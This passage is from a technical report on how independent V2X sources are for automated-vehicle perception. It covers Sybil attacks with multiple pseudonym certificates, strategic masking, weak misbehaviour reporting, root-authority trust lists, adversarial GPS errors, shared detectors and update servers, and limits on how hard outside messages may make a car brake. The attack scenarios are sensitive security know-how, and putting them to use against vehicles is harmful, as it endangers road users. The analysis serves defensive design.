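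A dishonest sender can use the mask too. Masking doesn't help it insert a fake object, because receivers discard whatever it masks, and Liu and colleagues argue that it therefore gains nothing. But a dishonest waiting car could mask the spot where the child is standing. This would leave her out without losing the car any trust, because receivers couldn't tell it from honest uncertainty. Liu and colleagues put such strategic masking outside their threat model.

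A second risk is that if a vehicle masks an area when its view conflicts with the majority's, a dishonest majority could get an honest vehicle to withdraw correct evidence. The tests didn't cover this because they had no dishonest senders. For example, if two dishonest cars report a child on a crossing that an honest roadside unit sees is empty, the unit might mask the crossing, leaving nothing to contradict the false report.

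Still, a vehicle seems to need some way to doubt its own view, because the attacker can aim the same objects at the receiving vehicle. If somebody tows the hollow structure in front of the turning car, the car's LiDAR pulses pass between the boards and hit the road. Its map then shows free ground, while the waiting car and the roadside unit both report an obstacle. Under CAD's normal rule, the turning car keeps its own map and treats the obstacle as inserted by an attacker. If it masked its own view instead, it would treat the ground as unknown and could use the two honest reports.

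## When outside sources count as independent

A second report of the child strengthens the first only if the two senders don't tend to be wrong together. If A is the event that one source misses her and B the event that the other does, the sources are independent when

$$
P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B)
$$

If they share something that can fail, such as a satellite signal, a detector or an owner, the left side can be many times larger than the right. A *common-cause failure* is one event that makes two or more supposedly separate sources fail together. The waiting car and the roadside unit may share more than the turning car can tell from their messages.

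### What a certificate proves

Receivers tell senders apart by their certificates. IEEE 1609.2 defines the American certificate format, and ETSI TS 103 097 defines the European one. Under both systems a car holds two kinds of certificate, both listed by ISO/TC 204, the ISO committee for intelligent transport systems. The first is a long-term *enrolment credential*, which proves to the authorities that the device is legitimate. The car uses it to request the second kind, short-lived certificates for signing messages. These are called authorisation tickets in Europe and pseudonym certificates in North America ("tickets" from here on).

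When the waiting car reports a child, it signs the message with the private key of one of its tickets. The turning car checks that the signature fits the message, that the ticket is valid now and permits this type of message, and that a chain of certificates leads from the ticket to a root authority it trusts. If these checks pass, nobody has altered the message since the sender signed it, and the signer had a key that an authority had certified for such messages. The checks don't show whether the child exists, or whether the next message, signed with a different ticket, comes from a different car.

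### One attacker, several senders

That last gap is deliberate. Laskov's *Security analysis & insights into C-ITS standard* (2026) points out that a car can broadcast its position up to 864,000 times a day, or ten times a second. If every message carried a fixed identity, anyone with a few receivers could follow the car across town. 5GAA's *Privacy by Design Aspects of C-V2X* (2020) therefore describes pseudonym certificates that contain no identifying information. Cars switch between them, so each car needs several that are valid at once. The first European certificate policy allowed up to 100 at a time, and the original American design provided 20 a week.

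An attacker who controls the waiting car can use several tickets at once instead of one after another. If the car sends three object lists under three tickets, each giving a different plausible position, the turning car receives three reports of the same nonexistent child. Security researchers call this a *Sybil attack*.

An attacker who uses several tickets to pose as several cars can badly mislead any method that counts senders. In the earlier scoring in powers of ten, a report from an unknown car added 2 and each view of empty ground subtracted 3. If the turning car and the roadside unit both see an empty crossing, four tickets from one attacker still give 8 − 6 = 2, or odds of 100 to 1 that the child is there. Each further ticket multiplies the odds by 100 and takes the attacker no effort.

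The turning car can test whether a sender exists by looking for a car at the sender's stated position. This works in the open but not behind the parked van. A tamper-resistant chip that signs with only one ticket at a time would also help, provided the attacker can't extract its keys. 5GAA's (2022) work on misbehaviour detection cites a 2019 proposal by Trauernicht and Bißmeyer for excluding Sybil attacks. A receiver without such protection should count all the unknown senders it can't see as a single source.

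### How a dishonest sender loses its tickets

ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026), known as TS 103 759, specifies how one station reports another. "Misbehaviour" covers honest faults as well as attacks. Suppose the turning car stops for the child, then gets a clear view and finds the crossing empty:

1. Its software decides whether the message was suspicious. ETSI sorts the possible checks into five classes, which include conflicts with the car's own sensors and conflicts with other stations' messages.
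2. It decides whether to file a report. The standard leaves this decision to the implementation.
3. It puts the original signed message and the evidence into a report, signs the report with one of its own tickets and encrypts it.
4. It sends the report when it has a suitable connection. This may be a mobile network, but ETSI also lists Wi-Fi at home, a charging station and the diagnostic port at a garage.
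5. A *misbehaviour authority* analyses the reports it receives and decides on a response, such as revoking a certificate.

ETSI states that reporting does not happen in real time and that a vehicle doesn't wait for the authority's decision. The turn lasts a few seconds, so the attack is over before the car sends the report.

The standard also supports reports about false objects less than other reports. It has specific data structures for messages about a car's own position and speed and for hazard warnings, but none for object lists. ETSI adds that the European certificate policy defers its requirements for misbehaviour reporting to a later release, but ETSI cites the 2018 release, and the policy has since reached release 3.0. *Misbehaviour Reporting in ETSI ITS Standard Considered Broken* (Yoshizawa and Preneel, 2022) harshly criticises an earlier version of the reporting scheme.

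To protect privacy, the report format must prevent the authority from linking a station's tickets to its long-term identity, so reports about one attacker's four tickets can look like reports about four cars. The American design deals with this through *linkage authorities*. 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025) explains that their inputs let the system revoke many of a car's pseudonym certificates in one step, without revealing the car's identity to the authority that issues the certificates.

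Whyte's presentation, published by the International Telecommunication Union, gives two ways to remove a bad sender. The system can put the sender's certificates on a revocation list or let them expire without issuing more. A revocation list protects only receivers that have downloaded it. Expiry needs no list but can be slow, since the first European policy let cars load certificates for up to three months ahead. Both methods reduce the number of known attackers on the road over weeks or months, but they don't protect the first victim.

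### Who stands behind the certificates

A certificate is only as trustworthy as the authorities above it. Anyone who controls a root authority can create any number of senders with valid certificates, and these would pass as cars or roadside units.

The European Commission publishes a trust list of accepted roots and the policy they must follow. The United States and Canada have no generally accepted policy. As a result, according to 5GAA, if two devices get their certificates from providers whose roots don't trust each other, neither device can trust the other's messages. 5GAA's draft policy proposes a common trust list that could be changed only if three of five "electors" signed the change. This is a sensible use of independence because a single compromised elector couldn't add a root. However, a compromised root already on the list would still be a common cause of failure for everything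 beneath it.

The draft also rules out using certificates where this "could lead directly to death, personal injury or severe environmental damage". Its examples are nuclear plants, aircraft navigation and weapons, but it also lists road safety among the system's purposes. It is therefore unclear whether the clause covers a car that brakes for a reported pedestrian, and anyone basing a safety argument on such certificates would need to find out.

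In Austria, roadside units and Volkswagen cars depend on the same certificate system, although they look like very different sources. An expert from the motorway operator ASFiNAG gives good reasons for this in CEDR's *Operation of Public Key Infrastructures*, a report for Europe's road authorities. In 2019, Volkswagen was the only manufacturer with the technology in production cars, and the operator wanted its warnings to appear in those cars, so it chose to sign its roadside messages under a certificate system that Volkswagen provides. The expert says that if the operator had moved to the EU's root alone, its messages would have been completely secure but the cars would have ignored them. The operator hopes to join the common European system.

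The European list may have its own weak point in how new roots are added. In the talk *All Cars Are Broadcasting*, which the Chaos Computer Club's video site released in November 2026, Misell (2026) set out to show how anyone can get their own root authority onto the EU's trust list. Misell also notes that the ESP32, a cheap microcontroller, can send and receive the messages because they are simple Wi-Fi packets. The radio is therefore no barrier, and security depends entirely on the certificates. According to Laskov's summary of the talk, the security architecture is acceptable, and the weakest link is the organisations responsible for establishing trust.

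How serious this is depends on which list the root is on. The EU keeps lists at several levels, and the lowest, L0, is mainly for tests and pilots (TeskaLabs, *C-ITS*, 2021). Production cars should ignore a root that appears only on L0. If an outsider could get a root onto a list that production cars use, counting certificates would be worthless as evidence.

All these systems also rely on the same few signature algorithms. Yoshizawa and Preneel warn that the current V2X certificate format does not provide for a switch to quantum-resistant algorithms. If someone broke the current algorithms, receivers could no longer verify any sender's identity.

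### Satellite positioning and time

Honest senders with separate certificates can still share a position error. *AdvGPS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested how much harm small position errors do when an attacker chooses them. The senders' LiDAR data is genuine, and only the positions used to place it in the receiving vehicle's frame are false.

The attack kept each false position within 1.118 metres of the true one along each horizontal axis and within 1.395 metres in height. These limits are average errors from a study of real satellite positioning. Within them, the attack searched in ten steps for the position that most disturbed the senders' points, their feature maps and the output of a stand-in detector, which was different from the attacked networks. The table gives average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5 on simulated scenes from OPV2V. The receiving vehicle alone scored 0.56.

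| Fusion network | Correct positions | Random errors within the limits | Chosen errors within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| F-Cooper | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| V2VAM | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| V2X-ViT | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| CoBEVT | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

With errors chosen by the attacker, every network did worse than the receiving vehicle alone. But random errors of the same size caused most of the loss. V2X-ViT lost 0.34 to random errors and another 0.16 when the attacker chose the errors. Part of the loss also comes from how detections are scored. If the box for a car 1.8 metres wide is 1.1 metres too far to one side, its IoU is about 0.24, so a car detected in the wrong place counts as a miss.

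The attack is unrealistically strong because Li and colleagues changed numbers in a dataset, whereas a real attacker would have to give each sender's receiver its own precise error. The search also evidently missed the worst case, since shifting a single horizontal coordinate reduced V2X-ViT's performance more (0.40) than shifting the full position did.

A real positioning fault may affect all the cars at a junction in the same way, and comparing their detections then won't reveal it. Suppose the cars use a correction service that makes satellite positions more accurate, and the service is wrong by a metre. In the alignment formula, the sender's position s and the receiving vehicle's position r shift by the same amount, so the shift cancels out. The cars' detections line up and pass every comparison, although every car is a metre from where it places itself on the map. Adding more cars with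 the same error increases the agreement but gives no further evidence that the positions are correct. A roadside unit with a surveyed position would expose the error, because the fault doesn't shift that position.

A simple spoofer is easier to notice because all the receivers it captures calculate the same position, and two cars can't be in the same place. Roadside units are not automatically safe from it, though, since one of the commercial units that Jiménez and Arquero-Gallego fooled was a roadside model.

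Cars usually set their clocks by satellite too. A small clock error misplaces moving objects. A large one may cause the receiving vehicle to treat fresh messages as stale and valid tickets as expired, and so lose all its outside sources at once.

### Detectors, maps and updates

Two cars from one manufacturer probably run the same detector, trained on the same data. If so, both are vulnerable to the same adversarial objects, and both may miss anything the training data lacked, such as a child in an unusual costume. A different manufacturer's car is a better second source, but perhaps not by much if both companies buy their perception software from the same supplier. Luo and colleagues note that roadside units use sensors and AI components similar to those in cars, so an attacker could adapt a known attack to roadside units or even attack both at once.

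Viewing an object from a different angle helps because many adversarial shapes work only from certain directions, a property TrustFlip depends on. It doesn't help in fog, which reduces the range of every camera and LiDAR at the junction.

A shared map is a less obvious link between sources. CAD, for instance, uses a map to discard laser points that are off the road. If roadworks have moved the crossing a few metres and every car still has the old map, each car will discard its points on the child as off-road clutter, and all their occupancy maps will show nobody there.

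Cars also receive software after they are sold. University of Gothenburg's *Your car's weakest spot may not be in the car* (2026) reports on a study of 413 vulnerabilities in automotive software from 2022 to 2024. Compared with the previous decade, the weaknesses had shifted from the car's own computers to the apps and cloud services around it. McRae's *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers* (2026) reports that more than a third stemmed from external apps, websites and cloud services. These figures cover all kinds of car software, and most such flaws don't give anyone control of perception. But an intruder on a manufacturer's update server, or just a faulty update, could change thousands of senders in one night.

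This matters in Europe because the Volkswagen group built so many of the equipped cars. Based on the figures given earlier, two equipped cars picked at random would both come from that group about 64% to 85% of the time.

### Reports that repeat another sender's

The roadside unit reports the child. The waiting car, which has a poor view, merges this report into its own object list and broadcasts the result. The turning car has two reports from honest senders with separate certificates, but both come from the same camera, so if the camera was wrong, both reports are wrong.

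A detection can also be repeated in a loop. The unit may treat the waiting car's message as confirmation of its own detection and raise its confidence, and the waiting car then passes on that higher confidence. A false detection could persist this way long after the camera has stopped producing it.

The cleanest solution is for senders to transmit only what their own sensors have detected. The European message has a code that marks information a station has combined from other stations' messages, so a receiver can leave those objects out when it counts sources. This only guards against repetition by honest senders, because the sender has to fill in the code correctly.

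If two estimates of the child's position each have a standard error of 0.4 metres, a receiver that treats them as independent will calculate a combined error of 0.28 metres. But if one is a copy of the other, the true error is still 0.4. *Covariance intersection*, which makes no assumption about whether the estimates share an origin, would keep the figure at 0.4, but it reduces the error less when the estimates really are independent.

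### Dependent-failure analysis, and why it doesn't cover attackers

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, requires a *dependent-failure analysis* wherever a safety argument relies on two elements being independent. Usually, this is because a designer wants to split a demanding safety requirement between two elements, each developed to a lower integrity level. The standard permits the split only if the elements are sufficiently independent.

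The analysis covers common-cause failures and *cascading failures*, in which a fault in one element makes another fail. Cooperative perception is also open to cascading failures, because outside data enters the vehicle's own computers. CP-FREEZER, the attack that floods the detector with boxes, can delay processing of the vehicle's own LiDAR data, and Luo and colleagues describe the roadside link as a new route into the vehicle's internal systems. The separate on-board detector mentioned earlier would avoid much of this risk.

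Analysts start by listing whatever connects the two elements, such as shared power or data, the same surroundings, identical parts, or a common design error. For each connection, they ask whether a plausible event could make both elements fail in a way that violates the safety goal. They then remove the connection or add a measure that controls it, and record why the remaining risk is acceptable. This relies largely on engineering judgement. IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 derives, also quantifies the dependence with the *beta factor*, the share of one element's failures that also affect the other. Its table for sensors ranges from 1% to 10%.

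ISO 26262 deals with faults, including random hardware failures and design mistakes, while a companion standard, ISO/SAE 21434, deals with attacks. Two LiDARs with separate power supplies and wiring are unlikely to break at the same time, so a designer can multiply their failure rates. But an attacker with two laser spoofers can make both fail at once. The product of the two rates doesn't measure how likely such an attack is, because that depends on whether the attacker thinks the result is worth a second spoofer.

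When the threat is an attacker, it is more useful to ask how much extra work it takes to defeat the second source after defeating the first. Defeating a second LiDAR requires another spoofer and a place to aim it from. Creating a second false identity takes no extra work, and neither does compromising a second car that trusts the same update server, once the attacker controls that server. Sources that look equally separate in a fault analysis can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to attack.

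### What 30% coverage is worth

Suppose the turning car's own sensors miss a child on the crossing once in 1,000 times, and an outside source that can see the crossing misses her once in 100. These figures are illustrative. Let m be the local miss rate, q the outside miss rate, β the share of local misses that also defeat the outside source, and c the coverage, meaning the chance that at least one honest outside source is present and can see the area. The chance that nobody detects the child is

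$$
P = m\,\big[\,1 - c\,(1-\beta)(1-q)\,\big]
$$

| Assumption | Chance that nobody detects her | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Own sensors only | 0.001 | – |
| Independent source, always present | 0.00001 | 99% |
| 10% of local misses also defeat the source | 0.00011 | 89% |
| The same, with coverage of 30% | 0.00073 | 27% |
| An attacker picks an uncovered place | 0.001 or more | 0% |

Shared failures alone make the result eleven times worse than simple multiplication would give. Low coverage then removes most of the remaining benefit. At 30% coverage, even a perfect outside source could achieve at most a 30% reduction.

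The formula also shows which improvements would help most. At 30% coverage, making the outside detector ten times better raises the reduction only from 26.7% to 27.0%, while doubling the coverage raises it to 53%. Once coverage is complete, shared failures cause most of the remaining misses. Cutting β from 10% to 1% then lowers the chance of a complete miss from 0.00011 to 0.00002, while a detector ten times better lowers it only to 0.00010.

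Cars alone are far from reaching 30%. If one European car in a hundred is equipped, about 36 cars would need a clear view of the crossing to give a 30% chance that at least one of them is equipped. With three cars in view, about 11% of all cars would have to be equipped and sending object lists to reach the same 30% chance.

The relevant coverage is also the coverage when the turning car's own sensors fail, not the average over the day. If its cameras do worst late on a wet night, when hardly any other cars are about, that coverage is lower than the average. A roadside unit doesn't depend on other cars being nearby, though the rain affects its camera too.

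An attacker also changes m. A successful removal attack on the turning car's LiDAR raises the car's miss rate from 0.001 to nearly 1, at least if it has no other sensor to fall back on. The chance of a complete miss is then about 0.01 if an honest outside source that the attacker has left alone can see the crossing, but it stays near 1 in an uncovered place. Outside data therefore helps far more during an attack than the 27% suggests, but only where it exists. The attacker chooses where to attack, so a fair average over all junctions would hide the uncovered places, where an attack is most likely to cause a complete miss.

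### A checklist for three kinds of source

No source has to meet every condition against every threat. A second Volkswagen is a good check against a laser aimed at the first, even though the two share a detector, a root and an update server, but it is a poor check against an adversarial object that it views from the same direction. The table assumes that the receiving vehicle and the roadside unit have separate owners, and that the roadside unit has its own camera or LiDAR.

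| Condition | Neighbouring car of another make | Car of the same make | Roadside unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker can't present it as several senders | Only if the receiver can see the car | Only if the receiver can see the car | Yes, if receivers know which stations belong there |
| Its certificates come from a different root | Possibly | Unlikely | Depends on the operator, as Austria shows |
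| It runs a different detector | Probably, unless the makers share a supplier | No | Possibly, but with similar technology |
| It views the spot from a different direction | By chance | By chance | Usually, but the attacker knows the direction |
| Its position doesn't rely on satellites | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, if someone has surveyed and stored it |
| Its clock doesn't rely on satellites | Rarely | Rarely | Only with a separate time source |
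| It uses a different map | Possibly | No | Yes, if the operator maintains its own |
| Its updates come through a different channel | Yes | No | Yes |
| It reports only its own detections | Only if designed to | Only if designed to | Only if designed to |
| It is present and can see the spot | By chance | By chance | Yes, where installed and unobstructed |
| Defeating it takes separate effort | Yes, for a laser attack | Yes for a laser, no for a compromised update | Yes, but the sensor is a fixed target |

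A roadside unit with a surveyed position and its own root comes closest to an independent source, and it is the only one of the three whose properties can be established in advance. The turning car can only infer the properties of a passing car. Tickets hide the owner by design, and although the identity of the issuing authority may suggest the make, the object list does not identify the detector, map or software version used to produce it. Without evidence to the contrary, the turning car should treat an unknown sender as a car of its own make.

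## Limiting what outside data may make the vehicle do

The turning car usually can't tell whether an unknown sender is independent, or even honest. But its designers can limit the harm of a false message by deciding in advance what a message from such a sender may make the car do. A false report of a child delays the car by a few seconds if it only makes the car slow down gently, but it could cause a rear-end collision if it triggers full braking. A false report that the crossing is empty could kill a child if it makes the car ignore her.

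| Permission | What an honest message gains | What a false message costs |
|---|---|---|
| Warn or slow gently | The car reaches the hidden crossing at a lower speed | Lost time |
| Add an obstacle | The car plans a stop before its own sensors can detect the child | A stop for nothing, or a swerve towards something real |
| Delete a locally detected obstacle | The car ignores a phantom created by a laser | The car may hit a person whom its own sensors had detected |
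| Trigger emergency braking | The car stops for a child who would otherwise appear too late | A sudden stop in front of following traffic |

### How hard a message may brake

In *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025), Zimmermann, Llatser and colleagues at the supplier Bosch propose a compromise between gentle slowing and emergency braking. V2X data may trigger a partial brake of 4 m/s², but only the car's own sensors may trigger the full emergency brake of 9 m/s², because harder braking requires data with a certified safety level, which V2X data doesn't have. The partial brake starts only at the last moment when it could still stop the car in time, and never earlier than a set time before the predicted collision.

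A follow-up study, *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (Zimmermann, Mönnich and colleagues, 2025), replayed in simulation 925 real German crashes in which the front of a car had hit the side of another car or a bicycle. With one radar and one camera, the emergency brake alone avoided 36.4% of them.

| Earliest partial braking before the collision | Partial brake alone | Partial and emergency brake |
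|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 74.4% | 88.3% |
| 1.5 s | 57.1% | 81.9% |
| 1.25 s | 41.0% | 75.5% |

The time limit matters because weak braking has to start early. If the brake takes about 0.16 seconds to respond and build up force, a car braking at 4 m/s² can stop within a 2-second limit from about 53 km/h, but within a 1.25-second limit from only about 31 km/h.

Letting V2X data trigger full braking would add little in these cases. With the 2-second limit, 11.7% of the crashes remained, including 4.4% in which the car was accelerating, which blocks both brakes by design. Stronger V2X braking under the same rules could therefore have avoided at most another 7%. These figures are optimistic because every vehicle had V2X and a perfect radio channel. The messages also contained the sender's own position and speed, and a list of objects detected by the sender would be less certain. Neither study simulated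 false messages.

How hard a false message can make a car brake can determine whether the car behind hits it. As a rough example, suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, one second apart, and the second driver takes a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If a false message makes the first car brake at 9 m/s², it stops in 10.7 metres. The second car needs 30 metres to stop but has only 24.6, so it hits the first. If the first car brakes at 4 m/s² instead, it stops in 24.1 metres, and the second car stops with 8 metres to spare.

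*Mode 0* (2026) proposes giving roadside units much more authority. A unit could order approaching vehicles to stop, and they would treat the order like a red light. The unit must first verify the hazard with its own sensors, independently of vehicles' reports. Traffic must also be too dense to count on every vehicle following ordinary advice in time, and the traffic authority must have approved such orders in advance. These conditions protect against a car that sends false reports, but not against a compromised roadside unit, which could stop every equipped vehicle in range and withhold the message that cancels the order. *S2V2X* (Pimentel, 2023) also considers V2X-based emergency braking and derives safety requirements for the data.

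### Adding caution without removing it

A simple rule would let outside data make the vehicle more cautious but never less. The turning car would slow down for a reported child even if its own sensors detected nobody, and it would still respond to a child its sensors detected even if outside data indicated that the crossing was empty.

The rule has to cover more than whether an object exists. Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, simulated a stationary car that reported a speed of 46 m/s (166 km/h). The car behind used the report to choose its own speed, accelerated from near standstill, and hit the stationary car two seconds later at 24 km/h. The false speed had made a real obstacle seem harmless. The simulation switched off the following car's normal safe-speed check while the car set its speed this way, so it shows what happens when messages can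 override that check. With the check on, the car would probably not have accelerated.

Across the whole simulation, false speed and motion reports raised the number of collisions from 66 to 105, though a vehicle was acting on a false message in only 17 of those. Runs with the other attack types had 60 to 76 collisions. Each type was run only once, so differences that small could be due to chance.

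Gaber and colleagues also recorded a case in which the harm spread through a car that sent accurate data. A stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating, and the car that received the report began to move. That car then accurately reported its own movement, which made a third car start moving too. The third car could have been affected even if it had rejected everything from the attacker.

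PosePert's "move-out" attack similarly makes the vehicle less cautious, by shifting a real obstacle half a metre out of the lane. To prevent this, the receiving vehicle must keep its own measurement of an object's position and speed unless the outside value would make it more cautious. It could also ignore outside data wherever its own view is good enough. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* considers this option, but notes that nobody has a reliable way to do it without losing information about hidden objects.

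Under the strict rule, a car also can't use outside data to drive faster past a blocked view, even though this is one of the main attractions of cooperative perception. In a left turn simulated in *Integrating occlusion awareness in urban motion prediction for enhanced autonomous vehicle navigation* (2024), a car that waited for its view to clear arrived 3.8 seconds later than one with full knowledge of the scene.

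Müller, Strohbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Motion Planning for Connected Automated Vehicles at Occluded Intersections With Infrastructure Sensors*, gave outside data this extra authority on public roads in Ulm, Germany. A house hid the traffic on the main road, and roadside sensors covered about 85 metres of it. Their automated car used the sensor data to merge without stopping when there was a gap. It calculated the risk of each manoeuvre as

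$$
p_{\text{risk}} = (1-p_{\text{rel}}) + p_{\text{rel}}\,p_{\text{objects}}
$$

where p<sub>rel</sub> is the estimated reliability of the perception data and p<sub>objects</sub> is the risk from the road users that the data contains. If the designers accept a risk of at most 1%, a reliability of 98% rules out the merge even when the road appears empty.

This limits how much a doubtful source can do, but the car estimates reliability from plausibility and agreement with its own sensors. A dishonest sender could therefore report everything the car can check correctly and omit a vehicle hidden behind a house. If the two object lists differ significantly, the car goes back to its own list, which is the wrong choice when somebody is attacking its sensors. The road tests included no attacks.

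### The German Aerospace Center's cautious state

Hasan, Shakeri and Westphal (2026), in *Leveraging External Hazard Data to Safeguard Automated Driving System*, follow the strict rule. Their design, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), extends an automated lane-keeping system for motorways. A separate program turns V2X data into a signal with only two values, namely whether there is a hazard ahead and how far away it is. The driving system has three states:

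- **Default:** normal automated driving.
- **Cautious:** a lower top speed, which the car reaches by braking comfortably, and no sideways manoeuvres unless it needs one to avoid a collision.
- **Fallback:** the existing safety responses, which are asking the driver to take over, bringing the car to a safe stop, or an emergency manoeuvre.

The distance that the car needs to slow from its normal top speed to its cautious speed is

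$$
d_{\text{tr}} = \frac{v_{\max}^2-v_c^2}{2a_{\text{tr}}}
$$

Slowing from 130 km/h (36.1 m/s) to 90 km/h (25 m/s) at 2 m/s² takes about 170 metres. The UN regulation for these systems requires a detection range of at least 150 metres at 130 km/h, so the car should start slowing about 320 metres before the reported hazard. With these example speeds, the transition rules are:

| Change of state | Outside report | Own sensors | Reported distance |
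|---|---|---|---|
| Default to Cautious | Hazard | Detect no hazard | More than 150 m, up to 320 m |
| Cautious to Default | Hazard | Detect no hazard | 150 m or less |
| Any state to Fallback | Irrelevant | Detect a hazard | Irrelevant |

If the hazard is real, the car is already at 90 km/h when its own sensors detect it. The constant braking needed to stop within the remaining distance d is

$$
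a_{\text{req}} = \frac{v^2}{2d}
$$

Slowing from 130 km/h to 90 km/h lowers the constant deceleration needed to stop within 150 metres from about 4.3 m/s² to 2.1 m/s². It also raises the time to collision at constant speed from 4.2 to 6 seconds.

Hasan and colleagues argue that the extended system is at least as safe as the original in five cases:

| Case | Result according to the paper |
|---|---|
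| 1. The report is correct | Safer, because the car has already slowed down |
| 2. The reported hazard doesn't exist | The car slows, detects nothing and returns to normal |
| 3. Nobody reports a real hazard | Same as the original system |
| 4. The hazard is closer than reported | Safer, because the car has slowed down partly |
| 5. The hazard is farther away than reported | Same as the original, because the car returns to normal too early |

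They then simulated a stationary hazard on a motorway in CARLA, with a normal speed of 90 km/h and a cautious speed of 60 km/h. The car's own sensors detected the hazard at about 75 metres. Each row is the average of ten runs.

| Behaviour | Speed at detection | Time to collision | Average required braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 86.5 km/h | 3.10 s | 3.31 m/s² |
| Cautious, correct report | 59.6 km/h | 4.50 s | 1.27 m/s² |
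| Cautious, hazard 50 m closer than reported | 71.5 km/h | 3.73 s | 1.96 m/s² |

Even the inaccurate report reduced the required braking by about 41%. The ten runs hardly differed because the scene was always the same, so they provide little evidence about other situations. They cover only Cases 1 and 4. The paper calls the second report "unreliable", but that report described a real hazard, and no run included a false warning.

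### Is it really at least as safe?

The claim seems right for a collision with the reported hazard. A message can only lower the car's speed, so the car never approaches the hazard faster than it would without V2X.

A single false warning causes little delay. Slowing to 90 km/h and then accelerating back to 130 km/h at 1 m/s² adds about 2.6 seconds to the trip. Hasan and colleagues add that comfortable braking creates no risk of a rear-end collision, but this is slightly too strong. If a car follows one second behind at 130 km/h and its driver doesn't react at all, it closes the gap in about 6 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds under emergency braking. The extra time makes a collision much less likely, but a distracted driver may still fail to react, and the simulation had no moving traffic.

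Repeated false warnings are a bigger problem. The design assumes that its data comes from trusted sources, so the case analysis covers mistakes but not deliberate abuse. An attacker driving nearby could keep reporting a hazard 200 metres ahead of the victim's current position. The reported distance would never fall to 150 metres, so the victim would never return to normal speed. Over 10 kilometres, this would delay the victim by about two minutes.

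The attacker may not have to keep transmitting to keep the car slow. Under the published rule, a car can leave the Cautious state only if the outside report is still present. Taken literally, this means that a car that slows for a warning and then loses the signal stays slow indefinitely. A real implementation would presumably have a timeout, but the paper leaves the handling of lost messages to future work.

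Limiting how long unconfirmed warnings can slow the car would reduce the damage from false ones, but an attacker could use up the allowed time just before a real hazard. Drivers may also switch off a system that keeps slowing down for nothing. *Know What, Know Why* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found in simulation that warnings cause less unnecessary braking when they include the reason for the hazard. This helps with genuine warnings, but an attacker can make up a reason too.

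One broadcast can also slow many cars at once, which the survey *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (2025) calls "swarm braking". The survey suggests having roadside units coordinate the warnings. This should prevent contradictory instructions, but it also makes each unit a more valuable target.

The most serious weakness appears when the receiving vehicle's own sensors are under attack. Suppose a broken-down car blocks the lane, another vehicle reports it correctly, and an attacker hides it from the receiving vehicle's LiDAR. The receiving vehicle slows to 90 km/h, detects nothing at 150 metres, and returns to normal driving. If it accelerates at 1 m/s² and no other sensor intervenes, it hits the car at about 110 km/h. The claim still holds, because the original system would have hit the car at 130 km/h. But the original system is a poor standard here because it had no information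 about the car, while the extended system received a correct warning and discarded it because the attacked sensor detected nothing.

A similar failure can happen without an attack. The rules treat "detects no hazard" the same way whether the sensors see an empty road or a lorry blocks their view. A similar rule at the junction would let the turning car speed up because its sensors don't detect the reported child behind the van, even though the car needed the report because the van blocks its view.

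The design also does not protect against a phantom. Any hazard that the car's own sensors detect leads to the Fallback state, and the outside signal cannot report that a place is visible and empty. Even if the waiting car and the roadside unit both detected a clear road, the receiving vehicle would still brake for the laser's fake car.

### Staying slow until something settles the conflict

A fairly simple change to the condition for leaving the Cautious state would fix the first two failures. The car would stay slow until two kinds of sensor, such as LiDAR and a camera, confirm that the ground at the reported spot is free. Another viewpoint could also establish whether the spot is free, either from an independent outside source or from the car itself once it has moved far enough to see past the obstruction.

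The car can usually keep moving while it waits. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) describes a planner that takes the next step of an optimistic plan only if a safe fallback will still exist afterwards, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. Otherwise, it carries out the fallback from the previous step. For the turning car, the fallback is to stop before the hidden half of the crossing. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car can stop in time from 33 km/h at 10 metres away, 22 km/h at 5 metres and 12 km/h at 2 metres. It can therefore creep forward until it sees behind the van, and a false report of a child delays it by a few seconds.

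The disruption is greater when moving forward doesn't resolve the conflict. A car that stops and waits for help can block the road, as happened during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on one day, but sometimes asked for confirmation first. So many requests arrived at once that the replies were late, which added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that stopped robotaxis blocked traffic and that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. The power cut therefore increased the need for confirmation while making it harder to get. An attacker who can create conflicts at many junctions could cause similar jams without causing a collision.

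Phantoms need a different exception, because outside data can only help here by making the vehicle less cautious. A limited exception would let the data postpone hard braking but never delete the object. By Bosch's braking figures, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 26 metres to stop with the partial brake and 14 metres with the emergency brake. If independent sources report free ground where the LiDAR shows a car, the receiving vehicle could wait until 14 metres to brake, which gives its camera or another viewpoint about 0.9 seconds to establish whether the object is real. If it still can't tell, it brakes fully and stops, even though the object may be a phantom.

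Those distances are for a dry road. In the German crash records, grip averaged 81% of the emergency brake's assumed value and fell as low as 18%. Zimmermann and colleagues identified this as the main reason the emergency brake failed, in 27.7% of all cases. The emergency brake needs about 16 metres at 81% grip and about 60 metres at 18%. A car without an estimate of the road's grip can't safely postpone braking at all.

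## Writing and testing the safeguard as a requirement

A manufacturer claims credit for outside data when its safety argument counts that data as one reason a risk is acceptably low. For the turning car, the claim might be that the roadside unit will report the child if an attacker hides her from the car's LiDAR. An engineer then has to turn the claim into a requirement that an assessor can check the car against.

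The requirement "V2X shall corroborate perception" is too weak. A car could arguably meet it by comparing two object lists once a minute and ignoring the result, or by accepting a dishonest sender's confirmation of a child who isn't there. Existing standards offer little guidance for writing a stronger requirement, because they mostly leave the handling of fabricated perception data to the manufacturer's judgement.

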